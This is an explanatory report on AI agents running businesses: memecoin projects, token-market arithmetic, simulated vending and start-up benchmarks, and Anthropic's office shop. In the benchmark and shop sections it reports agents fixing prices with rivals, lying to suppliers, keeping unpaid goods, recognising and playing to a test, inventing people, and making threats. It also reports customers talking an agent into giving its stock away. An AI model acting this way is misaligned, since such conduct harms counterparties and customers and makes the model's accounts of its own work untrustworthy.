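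The account had only a few dozen followers at first, Helm reported in The Information. Then Marc Andreessen began joking with it in public. On July 9, he sent $50,000 in bitcoin to a wallet that Ayrey had set up, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024). Andreessen said in DL News and elsewhere that the money was an "unconditional research grant" to the bot and its creator, and that he otherwise had nothing to do with GOAT and owned none.

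Truth Terminal had suggested a token launch to Andreessen, according to The Defiant's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts Its Own Memecoin*, but an anonymous developer created GOAT (Goatseus Maximus). The developer issued it on October 10 on Pump.fun, a website where anyone can issue a token. An X user then asked Truth Terminal for a wallet address to send it some GOAT. The bot provided one and endorsed the token, and buyers rushed in. Two weeks after its creation, GOAT had a market value of $722 million, according to McGrath (2024), in *Solana soars 19% thanks to an AI memecoin frenzy*. By then, a popular post, which the Daily Dot traced to an account called AISafetyMemes, had credited the AI with spawning a cryptocurrency worth $150 million.

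Ayrey let Truth Terminal write freely, but he removed racist material and chose which messages it answered. If he did so in October, then he, rather than the bot, decided that it should answer the offer of GOAT tokens, and that answer was probably the most valuable it ever wrote. The bot also needed Ayrey to move money, and he said he consulted it first.

GOAT peaked on November 17 at $1.36 a token and a market value of $1.36 billion, according to CryptoRank's *Goatseus Maximus*. McGrath (2024) reported in *Ew* that its market value had fallen to $510 million a month later. CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus* listed its market value at $14.1 million in late October 2026, 99% below the peak.

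In October 2024, Truth Terminal held about 1.93 million of the 1 billion tokens, or 0.2%. These were worth $1 million when the price first reached 52 cents, and would have been worth about $2.6 million at the peak. Ayrey reported holding another 1.25 million tokens. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026), a study of crypto projects that claim to invest with AI, listed Truth Terminal as managing $17,485 at the end of November 2025. The bot did not necessarily lose the difference, because Ayrey may have sold tokens or moved them elsewhere.

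### ai16z

The second token belonged to ai16z, an investment fund that its creator, a programmer known as Shaw, presented as run by an AI version of Marc Andreessen. The name plays on a16z, the nickname of Andreessen's venture capital firm. In October 2024, The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z to nearly $100 million* described the bot as "in charge" of about $1 million in assets, mainly another of Shaw's tokens. After Andreessen mentioned ai16z online, the market value of its token briefly approached $100 million.

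It is unclear how much the bot decided. The project's early notes, *ai16z week1*, describe several planned phases leading to an agent that could trade by itself based on community suggestions. Yu and colleagues could see the fund's transactions in the public ledger but could not tell whether the software had started a trade or a person had signed it by hand. The team behind ai16z told them that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight.

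People clearly made the larger decisions. *Ai16z Surpasses $1 Billion Market Cap as It Considers Memecoin Launchpad* (The Defiant) reports that the fund's community was debating at the end of 2024 whether to open a site for launching new tokens. *AI Token Infrastructure Outperforms Agents and Memecoins* (Squiffs, 2025) reports that the project was also turning from a fund into a supplier of Eliza, Shaw's free software for building AI agents. The project took the name ElizaOS in January 2025 to avoid confusion with Andreessen's firm.

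The token's market value passed $1 billion in late December 2024 and peaked at $2.72 billion in early January. By January 13, its price had halved in a week and its market value was $1.1 billion, according to The Block's *AI agent tokens reel from a steep market correction* (2025). Coinbase later listed it at $145 million, 95% below its high.

Yu and colleagues found that the fund's investments were worth at most $23 million, less than 1% of the token's highest market value. If the fund had paid out all its assets when they were worth the most, holders would have received about two cents for each of the 1.1 billion tokens. Some buyers had paid as much as $2.47 per token. Those buyers may have been betting on Eliza, which was for a time the top trending project on the code-sharing site GitHub. If so, the price reflected the work of human programmers more than the agent's investing.

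### Why a token's market value is not cash

If someone creates 1 billion tokens and sells one of them for $1, the token has a market value of $1 billion. The amount the other tokens would sell for depends on how much money buyers are ready to spend on them.

Many new tokens trade through a pool, a program that holds tokens and money and will exchange one for the other. The money is usually another cryptocurrency, but dollars make the example simpler. In a common design, the pool adjusts its price so that the number of tokens multiplied by the number of dollars stays the same. Suppose the pool holds 10 million tokens and $10 million, which makes the price $1, and investors hold the other 990 million tokens.

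One investor now sells 10 million tokens, or 1% of the supply. The pool then has twice as many tokens, so it must have half as many dollars:

10 million tokens × $10 million = 20 million tokens × $5 million

The investor receives $5 million for tokens that were worth $10 million on paper. The pool now holds 20 million tokens and $5 million, so the price is 25 cents, and the token's market value has dropped from $1 billion to $250 million.

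If the investors had sold all their tokens and nobody new had bought any, the pool would have ended up with 1 billion tokens and $100,000. The investors would have received $9.9 million in total, 1% of the $990 million their tokens had seemed to be worth.

Real tokens often also trade on ordinary exchanges, where falling prices may attract other buyers, but the money available can still be small. In April 2026, CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus* put GOAT's liquidity, roughly the tokens and money ready for immediate trading, at 7.64% of its $18.9 million market value, or about $1.4 million.

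A small holding is much easier to sell. Lazar thought that Truth Terminal could probably have turned a good part of its $1 million into cash in October 2024 without moving the price, because so many people were trading GOAT. The bot's $1 million was therefore closer to spendable money than GOAT's $1 billion market value was.

Yu and colleagues estimate that the combined gains of people who held the ai16z token reached $2.45 billion on paper, but had become a small combined loss by the end of February 2026. About two thirds of the 323,320 wallets had lost money, although one had gained $158 million. The figures are approximate because the method treats tokens that people received free as purchases. Two of the three researchers work for Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm with no obvious reason to exaggerate such losses.

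Shares in a private start-up can be hard to sell too, but if the start-up makes a profit, its owners can benefit without selling their shares. GOAT earns nothing, so its owners can benefit only if someone buys it from them.

### Fridman's billion-dollar company

Both tokens meet the part of Fridman's definition that Huang relied on, since Fridman asked for a billion dollars and, as Huang pointed out, "didn't say forever". GOAT had fallen below $1 billion within five weeks of its peak, and ai16z was still above it about two weeks after first reaching it. The rest of the definition fits much less well:

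| What Fridman asked for | GOAT and Truth Terminal | ai16z |
|---|---|---|
| Worth more than $1 billion | Yes, but as a token | Yes, but as a token |
| An AI starts it | No, an anonymous developer did | No, Shaw did |
| An AI runs it | There was no company to run | Unclear for the trades, no for the larger decisions |
| A product | None apart from the token | Free software that people wrote |
| Customers | Only people buying the token | People buying the token, and users of the free software |

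Truth Terminal resembles the digital influencer that Huang imagined, but an influencer with a business sells something, such as advertising or merchandise. Customers for Huang's 50-cent app would likewise pay because they wanted to use it. People bought GOAT because they found it funny or, more often, because they hoped to sell it for more. A token's price can rise for as long as new buyers expect it to, even if they don't think the token is worth the price for any other reason.

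### Whether attracting attention is an ability

A defender of these cases could reply that directing a crowd's attention is a real and commercially valuable ability. Companies spend heavily on advertising, and brands pay celebrities for a single post. Truth Terminal promoted GOAT, a joke token, and within days the token's market value reached hundreds of millions of dollars. An AI chatbot also thought up Fartcoin, which an unidentified person launched in October 2024 and which passed $1 billion in market value that December. Dogecoin, the best-known joke token, took eight years to reach that value.

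Truth Terminal's posts probably deserve some of the credit for GOAT's success. The bot had been spreading the Goatse Gospel for months before anyone made a token based on it, so it supplied the joke as well as the publicity. Shortly before GOAT, someone launched a token in honour of Fi, another AI account on X, but it did not succeed.

But as with HustleGPT, much of the attention had other causes. Andreessen's posts made Truth Terminal well known, and he mentioned ai16z just before its first jump in value. Lazar describes swarms of automated accounts on X that look for popular memes and advertise tokens based on them, so GOAT had many promoters besides Truth Terminal. The timing was also lucky. Yu and colleagues found that tokens tied to AI agents mostly peaked within the same few weeks, regardless of what each project was doing, which suggests a general craze drove up the value of all of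 them.

GOAT's buyers apparently cared a great deal about the story that an AI was writing Truth Terminal's posts. In October 2024 the token's price plunged after someone took a misspelling in the posts as a sign that a human was writing them, even though the posts were as funny and persuasive as before. An equally funny human writer could not have offered buyers that story, and the advantage it gave Truth Terminal should shrink as AI accounts become more common.

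By September 2025, people had launched more than 17,000 agents on Virtuals, a platform for creating AI agents and selling tokens tied to them. Yu and colleagues traced the wallets of ten investment agents from Virtuals and the Eliza software. The peak market values of the agents' tokens ranged from $428,000 to $2.72 billion, and only ai16z passed $1 billion. With so many agents, a few would probably have become famous by luck alone. There would be much better evidence that an agent can draw a crowd if it did so repeatedly from a new account, with no famous investor and nobody choosing its replies.

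## Simulated companies run by AI agents

Researchers can rerun a simulated company as often as their budget allows, whereas they can't rerun October 2024 to see whether Truth Terminal would attract a following again. Since early 2025, several groups have put AI agents in charge of businesses that exist only as software, including vending machines, supermarkets, start-ups and, in the case of the AI company Skyfall, a theme park. The money is imaginary, but the agent has much the same job as a real manager. It reads messages, orders stock, sets prices and deals with the results over months of simulated time.

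### What a simulation allows

A simulation can start every agent with the same cash, suppliers and customers, which makes their results easier to compare. If one agent earns $3,000 from a real candle shop and another earns $1,000 from a shop across town, the first agent may be better at the job, or its street may be busier. A simulation can also run months of trading in hours, without anyone being harmed by an agent's bad orders.

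Researchers can also repeat the test to see how much luck matters. *AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models five times each through a simulated vending business. GLM 5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged almost the same profit, $2,884 and $2,834, but GLM's results varied much less. Its true average is probably between about $2,400 and $3,300, and that of Opus between about $800 and $4,800. After a single run each, either model could easily have been $1,000 ahead.

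Researchers can also run a rule-based baseline from the same starting conditions as the agent. A simulation gives them this control, but they have to decide how the customers and suppliers behave. If they get this wrong, an agent can do well for reasons that would not apply in a real market.

### One simulated day

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoVend*, built their simulation from six months of sales records for 99 real vending machines. An agent runs 20 machines in places such as factories, campuses and offices for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan (roughly $5,700). Each day goes like this:

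1. Stock that the agent ordered three days earlier arrives at a shared warehouse. The simulator charges 4 yuan in rent for each machine and 0.03 yuan for each item in the warehouse.
2. The agent reads a short report on its cash, recent profit, stock and sales. It can look up more, such as the weather forecast or how one product is selling at one machine.
3. It decides what to buy from a catalogue of 1,372 products, pays immediately, and changes any prices it wants to change.
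4. It sends staff to restock machines. Each visit costs 35 yuan per machine, whether they deliver one packet or a hundred.
5. The agent ends the day, and the simulator calculates how many customers buy each product.
6. The simulator adds the takings, deducts the cost of the visits and moves on to the next day.

Even this simple business requires planning. If a snack costs 2 yuan and sells for 4, the agent must sell 18 packets to pay for one visit. If it waits until the shelf is empty before ordering, it loses at least three days of sales. If it orders too much, the unsold stock expires after 30 or 90 days, and selling an expired item brings a fine of 1,000 yuan.

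Pricing is harder because the agent never sees the formula for demand. In the simulator, a product's attraction to customers is proportional to its price raised to a power between −2.4 and −3.5, depending on the location. With a power of −3, a 10% price rise cuts attraction by about 25%. Suppose sales change in proportion to attraction, and the snack sells 100 packets at 4 yuan each, for a total profit of 200 yuan. At 4.40 yuan it sells about 75 packets and makes 180 yuan, while at 3.60 it sells about 137 and makes nearly 220. The agent has to discover this by trying different prices, while the weather and holidays also affect sales.

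Shi and colleagues tested their demand model on eight weeks of real sales that they had held back. It reproduced total sales to within 0.7% but was much less accurate for single machines, where the weekly errors added up to 47% of sales. They chose the exponents in the price formula rather than estimating them from the records, so an agent that prices well in AutoVend might not do so on a real campus.

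### Collapses in long runs

*Vending-Bench*, an earlier and much smaller simulation, drew attention to how badly agents could fail over time. Backlund and Petersson (2025), founders of the start-up Andon Labs, gave an agent one vending machine and $500, and charged it a fee of $2 a day. The agent searched the web for wholesalers and ordered from them by email. GPT-4o wrote the wholesalers' replies. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row.

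The best model of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged a net worth of $2,218 over five runs. One human volunteer, who had five hours and no previous knowledge of the task, finished with $844. Yet Sonnet's worst run ended with $476 and no sales. The volunteer thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however many times they tried, but this can't be checked with only one human attempt.

Many of the failures began when a supplier's email gave an expected delivery date and the agent tried to stock the machine that morning, before the goods had arrived. In Sonnet's shortest run, instead of waiting a few hours, the agent declared the business closed, noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, and emailed the FBI to report an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money, although the goods had arrived, and sent legal threats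 with shorter and shorter deadlines, the last of them one second. In another run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages describing its actions instead of carrying them out.

Running out of memory does not seem to explain the collapses. The agents could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of their history, but Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its history exceeded that limit. GPT-4o mini did worse when Backlund and Petersson doubled its memory.

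A short test would probably miss this weakness. An agent with a 99% chance of avoiding a fatal mistake on any given day looks reliable for a week, but it has less than a 3% chance of avoiding one for a year. If the daily chance is 99.9%, the yearly chance is about 69%.

### A full year of trading

Andon Labs has since replaced the original test with *Vending-Bench 2*, which runs for a full simulated year, again starting with $500. According to Epoch AI, the new version added dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds.

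Vending-Bench 2 also changed the scoring to count only the money in the bank. The original Vending-Bench added unsold stock at its wholesale price, and in Sonnet's highest-scoring run the agent kept ordering new products when it already had plenty in storage. Only one of Sonnet's five runs ended with more than $500 in cash, and it was not the highest-scoring one.

By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) put GPT-6 Sol second with $14,428. Claude Opus 5 had $11,182, Grok 4.7 had $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 had $9,235, less than its predecessor. Collapses like those of 2025 could no longer have been common among the leading models, since a few failed runs would have sharply lowered these averages.

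Astra turned $500 into 31 times as much in a simulated year. Suleyman's test requires a tenfold increase in a few months, but from $100,000, which is much harder to multiply. One vending machine can serve only so many customers a day, so an agent that began with $100,000 could not usefully spend most of it on stock. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year, around four times Astra's result, though it calculated this figure rather than measuring a person's performance.

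Claude Fable 5.2, a newer model, did surprisingly badly, coming 12th. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon Labs' results, describes how the model recognised the test and recalled from the original paper that every product had a price sensitivity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and a customer's complaint for an exam question. It was partly right, because the test includes such difficulties by design. But it also bargained weakly and placed only orders too small for wholesale prices.

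This may be a false negative, since an agent that suspects everyone of being part of a test may trade more boldly in a real shop, but the agent could also be timid in general. Either way, once researchers have described a simulation publicly, later models are familiar with it, and their scores partly depend on how they react when they recognise it.

### Profit from lies and price-fixing

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing vending machines at the same location and can email one another, trade goods and send money. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 on a busy San Francisco street. All three were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut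 its price to $2.14 and became the cheapest seller on the street.

Sol won with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Vending Times reports that Opus 5 had the highest balance, $11,182, but that figure was its average when it ran a machine without competitors.

Other models have fixed prices too. Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 got all three rivals to agree to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* says that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. In September, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not fix prices, but Andon Labs found that all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok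 4.7 had a written policy of not mentioning duplicate shipments.

Such conduct can be very profitable. Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it was a loyal customer ordering more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", although it was also buying elsewhere, and obtained a 40% price cut. Suppose an agent buys 3,000 packets of crisps for $1 each and sells them for $2 each, making $3,000. If a lie cuts the purchase price to 60 cents, the profit rises to $4,200, and the final balance doesn't show that the extra $1,200 came from a lie.

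Dishonesty does not reliably produce a high score, though. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 and earned less, which fits the idea that lying raises earnings. But Fable 5 went back to lying and ended with only about $5,700, roughly half as much as Opus 4.7. Because these models differ in many ways besides honesty, a better experiment would run the same model twice, once with an explicit ban on deception, and compare the balances.

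The misconduct is also hard to interpret because the instructions tell the agent to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. An agent that recognises a simulation might treat a lie to a supplier as a bluff in a card game, which would make the lies weaker evidence of how it would treat real people. The profit would still be no better as evidence of business ability, because Suleyman's 2026 version requires the agent to make its money legally, which rules out fixing prices with competitors.

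The simulated suppliers may also be too easy to fool. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) criticises Vending-Bench because a supplier played by a language model can reward an agent's unrealistic promises. Human suppliers also give discounts to customers who promise large orders, but if the orders don't arrive, they can withdraw the discount, demand payment in advance or warn other suppliers. Opus 4.6 placed only one more order with the supplier it had called its exclusive partner, and kept the savings.

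### Clients who deceive the agent

In other simulations, the agent itself can be cheated. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a start-up with $200,000 and eight employees to run for a simulated year. The company earns money by completing contracts before a deadline, and each success makes later work for the same client easier. But about a third of the clients are hostile. Once the agent accepts one of their contracts, the work at least triples, and the company almost always misses the deadline and pays a penalty of 35% of the advertised fee. Hostile clients offer competitive fees, so the agent can identify them only by noticing that their contracts keep failing.

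The agent also has to remember which clients are hostile. It sees only its last 20 turns and whatever it has written in a notebook, so if it does not write down a hostile client's name, it will probably make the same mistake a month later.

He and colleagues tested 12 models, three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $1.27 million, GLM-5 with $1.21 million and GPT-5.4 with just over $1 million. Two others made smaller profits, and the remaining seven lost money. The three leaders used their notebooks far more than most of the others and mostly avoided the hostile clients.

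However, the models did not always act on their own good notes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote itself a rule to take one contract at a time, then accepted four on the next turn without inspecting them. Grok 4.20 correctly noted that it had one month of money left but carried on as before until it went bankrupt. Both models might have earned credit for these notes in a written exam on business strategy.

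Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, took almost no notes and repeated the same four commands every turn: accept a contract, assign all eight employees, start work and move on. It accepted 12 hostile contracts in a run and failed all of them, yet it finished with an average of $394,000, nearly double its starting money. It would have passed a test that required only a profit, even though it never learned which clients to avoid.

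### A software company with a million dollars

CEO-Bench requires a much wider range of decisions. The agent runs a fictional subscription-software company called NovaMind for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertisements, funding research and negotiating with large clients. The market contains 26 groups of customers whose budgets and standards the agent cannot see, and competitors keep raising customers' expectations.

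Chen and colleagues avoided gullible suppliers by using explicit formulas for nearly everything. A customer subscribes only if the product's quality exceeds that customer's minimum for the price, so an agent cannot win a sale by making an impossible promise. But the simulation represents the product only as a number for quality, so an agent cannot invent a new feature that customers turn out to love.

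Investment usually pays off late, so a low balance after the first month can make a good strategy look like a failure. In its best run, Claude Fable 5 had spent its cash down to about $626,000 by day 30 but finished with $12.6 million.

Only three of the 16 models finished above $1 million in the best of their three runs. Fable 5 came first, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. Sol's other two runs ended in bankruptcy at around day 190, and Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 each went bankrupt once. If Sol's developer had published only the best run, Sol would have looked like a brilliant manager, and readers would not have known that it usually bankrupts the company.

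The software around the model also affected the results. Chen and colleagues used a simple program that let each agent run code and keep a memory file. When they instead ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the coding tools made by the models' developers, both models took fewer actions per simulated day and earned less. A poor score may therefore be partly due to the software.

These results, like those of YC-Bench, predate GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2. Newer models might do considerably better, as OpenAI's have on Vending-Bench 2, but Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 are a reason not to assume so.

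### Losing to a simple program

None of the models in CEO-Bench beat its rule-based baseline, which finished with $15.8 million. The baseline kept its prices fixed, targeted one group of customers, spent a set amount on development and advertising, and adjusted its computing capacity to demand. It did no market research and never negotiated.

The comparison is less damaging to the models than it looks. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of the program in the same simulated world and reported the best one. The program also read the most effective advertising channel for its customers directly from the simulator's table, while the agents had to work it out from sales data. The result still shows that a steady, simple strategy could have earned more than any agent did. Chen and colleagues estimate that up to about $2.2 billion was possible. They describe this as a rough calculation, in which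 they multiplied their first figure by 0.49 to allow for friction.

YC-Bench has a weaker baseline, which any capable agent should be able to beat. The baseline program always takes the contract with the highest fee, assigns everyone to it and ignores the client's history.

AutoVend's baseline is the fairest of the three because it uses only the information available to the agents. It applies a classic rule for deciding how much to stock. If running out of a snack loses 3 yuan of profit per missed sale and each unsold packet costs 1 yuan, the best stock level is enough to meet demand 3/(3+1), or 75%, of the time. The program estimates demand from the last 30 days of sales, restocks every week, and tests small price changes to see if they raise profit.

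Only GPT-6.1 Sol beat it, but it did so in all three of its runs. None of the other four models beat it in any run:

| Manager | Final assets (yuan) | Gain per dollar spent on the model (yuan) | Profit lost to poor pricing (yuan per machine per day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,350 | 1,117 | 30.18 |
| Rule-based baseline | 210,970 | No model | 4.32 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,430 | 7,023 | 2.45 |
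| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133,920 | 31,010 | 4.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,040 | 3,235 | 1.32 |
| Kimi K3 | 91,520 | 1,920 | 3.29 |

The baseline, a program without a language model, multiplied its money by five, while Kimi K3 more than doubled its money. Without that comparison, all five models would look successful, since every run finished well above 40,000 yuan.

An agent that learns from experience should earn more per day over time. But in 13 of Shi and colleagues' 15 runs, daily growth was slower over days 136–165 than over days 16–45. DeepSeek, for example, made more gross profit in the later period but spent most of the increase on storage and visits. The season and holidays had also changed, so the slowdown does not prove that the agents had learned nothing.

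Some of the agents' mistakes suggest poor learning. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send out more units of a product than the warehouse held, corrected the error, and made the same four impossible requests five days later. In one run, Kimi K3 ordered another 80 packets of a product when it had 2,158 unsold. The simulator values unexpired stock at what it cost, so the extra packets did not lower Kimi's final assets unless they expired or added to the rent before day 180.

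### Counting the cost of the model

GPT-6.1 Sol earned the most in AutoVend, but it gained the least for each dollar spent on running the model. It gained about 269,000 yuan at a rate of 1,117 yuan per dollar, which implies a bill of roughly $240 per run. DeepSeek gained about 94,000 yuan and cost about $3 to run. GPT's gain was nearly three times as large, but it cost about 80 times as much to run.

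Whether this makes DeepSeek the better manager depends on whether the owner is short of machines or of money for AI. For an owner with one network of 20 machines, the figure that matters is the gain minus the AI bill, not the gain per dollar spent on AI. GPT's $240 bill is less than 1,700 yuan at about seven yuan to the dollar, so GPT is still far ahead. An owner who could spend only $240 on AI could run 80 networks with DeepSeek and gain around 7.5 million yuan in total. However, that would require 1,600 machines and 3.2 million yuan to start them, and few owners with that many machines would have so little to spend on AI.

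The cost of running the model matters much more for a small business. If GPT earned a corner shop $200 more than DeepSeek over the same period, the owner would still be about $37 worse off with GPT, because it would cost about $237 more to run.

In YC-Bench, GLM-5 finished with 95% as much money as Opus 4.6 and cost about $8 per run, compared with $86 for Opus 4.6. Subtracting these costs from the simulated profits would make little sense, because the designers chose the size of the imaginary contracts. If they had made every fee, wage and bank balance ten times smaller, the agents would have faced the same decisions, but the cost of each run would have been ten times larger relative to the profit.

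### What a final balance hides

GPT-6.1 Sol was the most successful manager in AutoVend because it chose products well and kept its machines full, but it was by far the worst at pricing. Shi and colleagues calculated how much more profit each agent could have expected if it had priced the stock on its shelves better. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the shortfall was about 30 yuan per machine per day. That adds up to nearly 109,000 yuan over 20 machines and 180 days, although better prices would also have changed how fast the stock ran out.

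Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed the opposite pattern. It had the best prices and wasted the least stock, but its machines were completely empty a quarter of the time, which left less stock to waste.

A simulated company can also end with a high balance after its business has collapsed. In their best CEO-Bench runs, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol gained many customers and later let the number fall to zero, Sol by day 420. Both kept the cash and beat nearly every other model. This was sensible because only cash on day 500 counted, but a buyer would pay nothing for NovaMind beyond its bank balance. Fable 5 still had paying customers in the final week, yet its balance differed from Sol's by only 12%. Huang's imagined app, which makes a fortune and closes after a few months, would also do well if only final cash counted.

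Cheng and colleagues added three measures to their vending simulation that help distinguish such cases. One is whether the agent survives, since it goes bankrupt if it loses $500. Another is whether it completes the year, since the simulator stops any agent that goes 20 days without a successful order. Hy3 Preview earned an average of $1,555 but reached day 365 in only one of its five runs. In the other four, it made money and then stopped ordering stock.

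The second measure is the average profit over time. If p(d) is the total profit up to the end of day d, the average is

A = (p(1) + p(2) + … + p(365)) / 365

Suppose one agent earns $2 every day and ends the year with a profit of $730. Its running profit, averaged over the year, is $366. Another agent is $200 in debt for the first 300 days, then recovers steadily and also reaches $730 on the last day, but its average is about −$116. The difference matters to an owner who needs money for rent in June. Similarly, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro finished with an average profit of $495 across its runs, but its running profit averaged −$10 over the year. It had spent much of the year trying to stock products that did not fit the machine.

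The third is the largest fall from an earlier peak. If an agent's profit climbs to $1,000, drops to $300 and ends at $1,500, its largest fall is $700. In a version of the simulation without unexpected incidents, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 had similar average profits over time, $1,237 and $1,192. But GPT-5.4's largest fall averaged $125, compared with $728 for Kimi. Kimi's daily earnings also halved between the first and last three months of the year, while GPT-5.4's grew by a third. These differences give an owner good reason to prefer GPT-5.4 for a second year.

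AI agents compare more favourably with simple programs in AhaBench. A program that restocked by a fixed routine lost $257. A better-tuned one made $1,365, but it stopped after an average of 101 days. The strongest models completed the year with larger profits, so fixed rules do not always beat AI agents. The outcome depends on how well the rules suit the business and how much whoever wrote them knew about it.

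All these measures assess how an agent runs a business somebody else designed. The agent does not have to decide to sell snacks, find out whether anyone wants them or persuade a bank to open an account. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they also left out legal compliance, security and raising money. The omitted tasks may be the hardest. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that when Andon Labs had newer models devise and run real businesses, all 15 lost money in the first 77 hours. However, few human founders make a profit that quickly either.

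## Shops and a café run by AI agents

After testing AI agents on simulated vending machines, Andon Labs began giving them businesses with real customers. It started in 2025 with a fridge in Anthropic's San Francisco office, then in April 2026 opened a shop in the same city and a café in Stockholm. The office fridge lost money at first and later made some. The shop and café have not yet made a profit.

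### The shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed the shop for about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. Anthropic nicknamed the agent Claudius and told it to make a profit.

Claudius decided what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder, and it answered customers on the messaging app Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also posed as the wholesalers, and Claudius's emails reached nobody else. Claudius therefore never had to negotiate a good price with a real supplier, although its customers were real.

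Claudius lost money, mostly because it was too obliging. An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others then wanted one too. Claudius bought a large batch and sold the cubes for less than it had paid. It also gave nearly everyone a 25% discount for working at Anthropic. If an item costs $2 and sells for $3, that discount cuts the profit from $1 to 25 cents. When an employee pointed out that 99% of the customers worked at Anthropic, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

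Claudius also missed easy profits. One customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. Six cans cost $15 online, but Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a while, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

On March 31, Claudius described a conversation with Sarah from Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking firm and claimed to have signed its contract in person at the Simpsons' home address. The next morning, it promised to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it had no body, it tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal after noticing that it was April Fool's Day and making up a meeting in which security had explained everything as a prank. Anthropic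 does not know what triggered the episode, which resembles the collapses in Vending-Bench except that Claudius recovered and kept running the shop.

Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but thought that better tools and firmer instructions could fix many of the failures.

### The second phase

The shop did much better later in 2025, according to Anthropic's follow-up, also titled *Project Vend* (2025). Claudius ran first on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then on Sonnet 4.5, and it had opened branches in New York and London. Few weeks now ended in a loss. Claudius could see what it had paid for each item, compare prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering, though it still had to check with a person before buying anything.

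One of the most effective changes was a rule that when a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to research the cost and delivery time before quoting a price. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became realistic. Some of the credit belongs to the people who wrote the rule after watching Claudius fail for a month, because a human shopkeeper would probably have started checking costs unprompted after the first few cubes.

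Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. A third agent, Clothius, designed T-shirts and stress balls, and many of its products made a decent profit.

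No one can tell how much the newer models contributed, because the tools, the instructions and the management changed within the same few months. Anthropic says its employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, and a shop earns more when people stop trying to cheat it, even if its manager is no better. Running Sonnet 3.7 for another month with the new tools would have helped separate these causes.

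### The Wall Street Journal's machine

Anthropic then let reporters at The Wall Street Journal try the first and second set-ups in their newsroom, so the machine presumably ran on Sonnet 3.7 and later on one of its two successors. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* recounts that the reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock and it went bankrupt. Il Sole 24 Ore describes the result as a sort of socialist revolution, with free snacks and a free PlayStation 5. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) also mentions a live fish.

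These customers were unusual because Anthropic had invited them to find the machine's weaknesses, and they had plenty of time and a story to write. Most people buying a packet of crisps would not bother trying to trick it. But a shop with thin margins can't afford many customers who do. Suppose a machine makes $1 on an ordinary sale, and one customer in 100 persuades it to give away an item that cost $100. The other 99 sales bring in only $99 of profit, so the machine loses money. Tricks also spread, and if the same agent ran 1,000 shops, a trick that worked in one would probably work in all of them.

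Newer agents seem harder to fool. By June 2026 the office machine had become "a bit boring", according to Fortune (2026). Fortune's staff tried to trick a newer agent and failed. In the post announcing its San Francisco shop, quoted in *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*, Andon Labs called vending machines "too easy" for the best models.

### Andon Market

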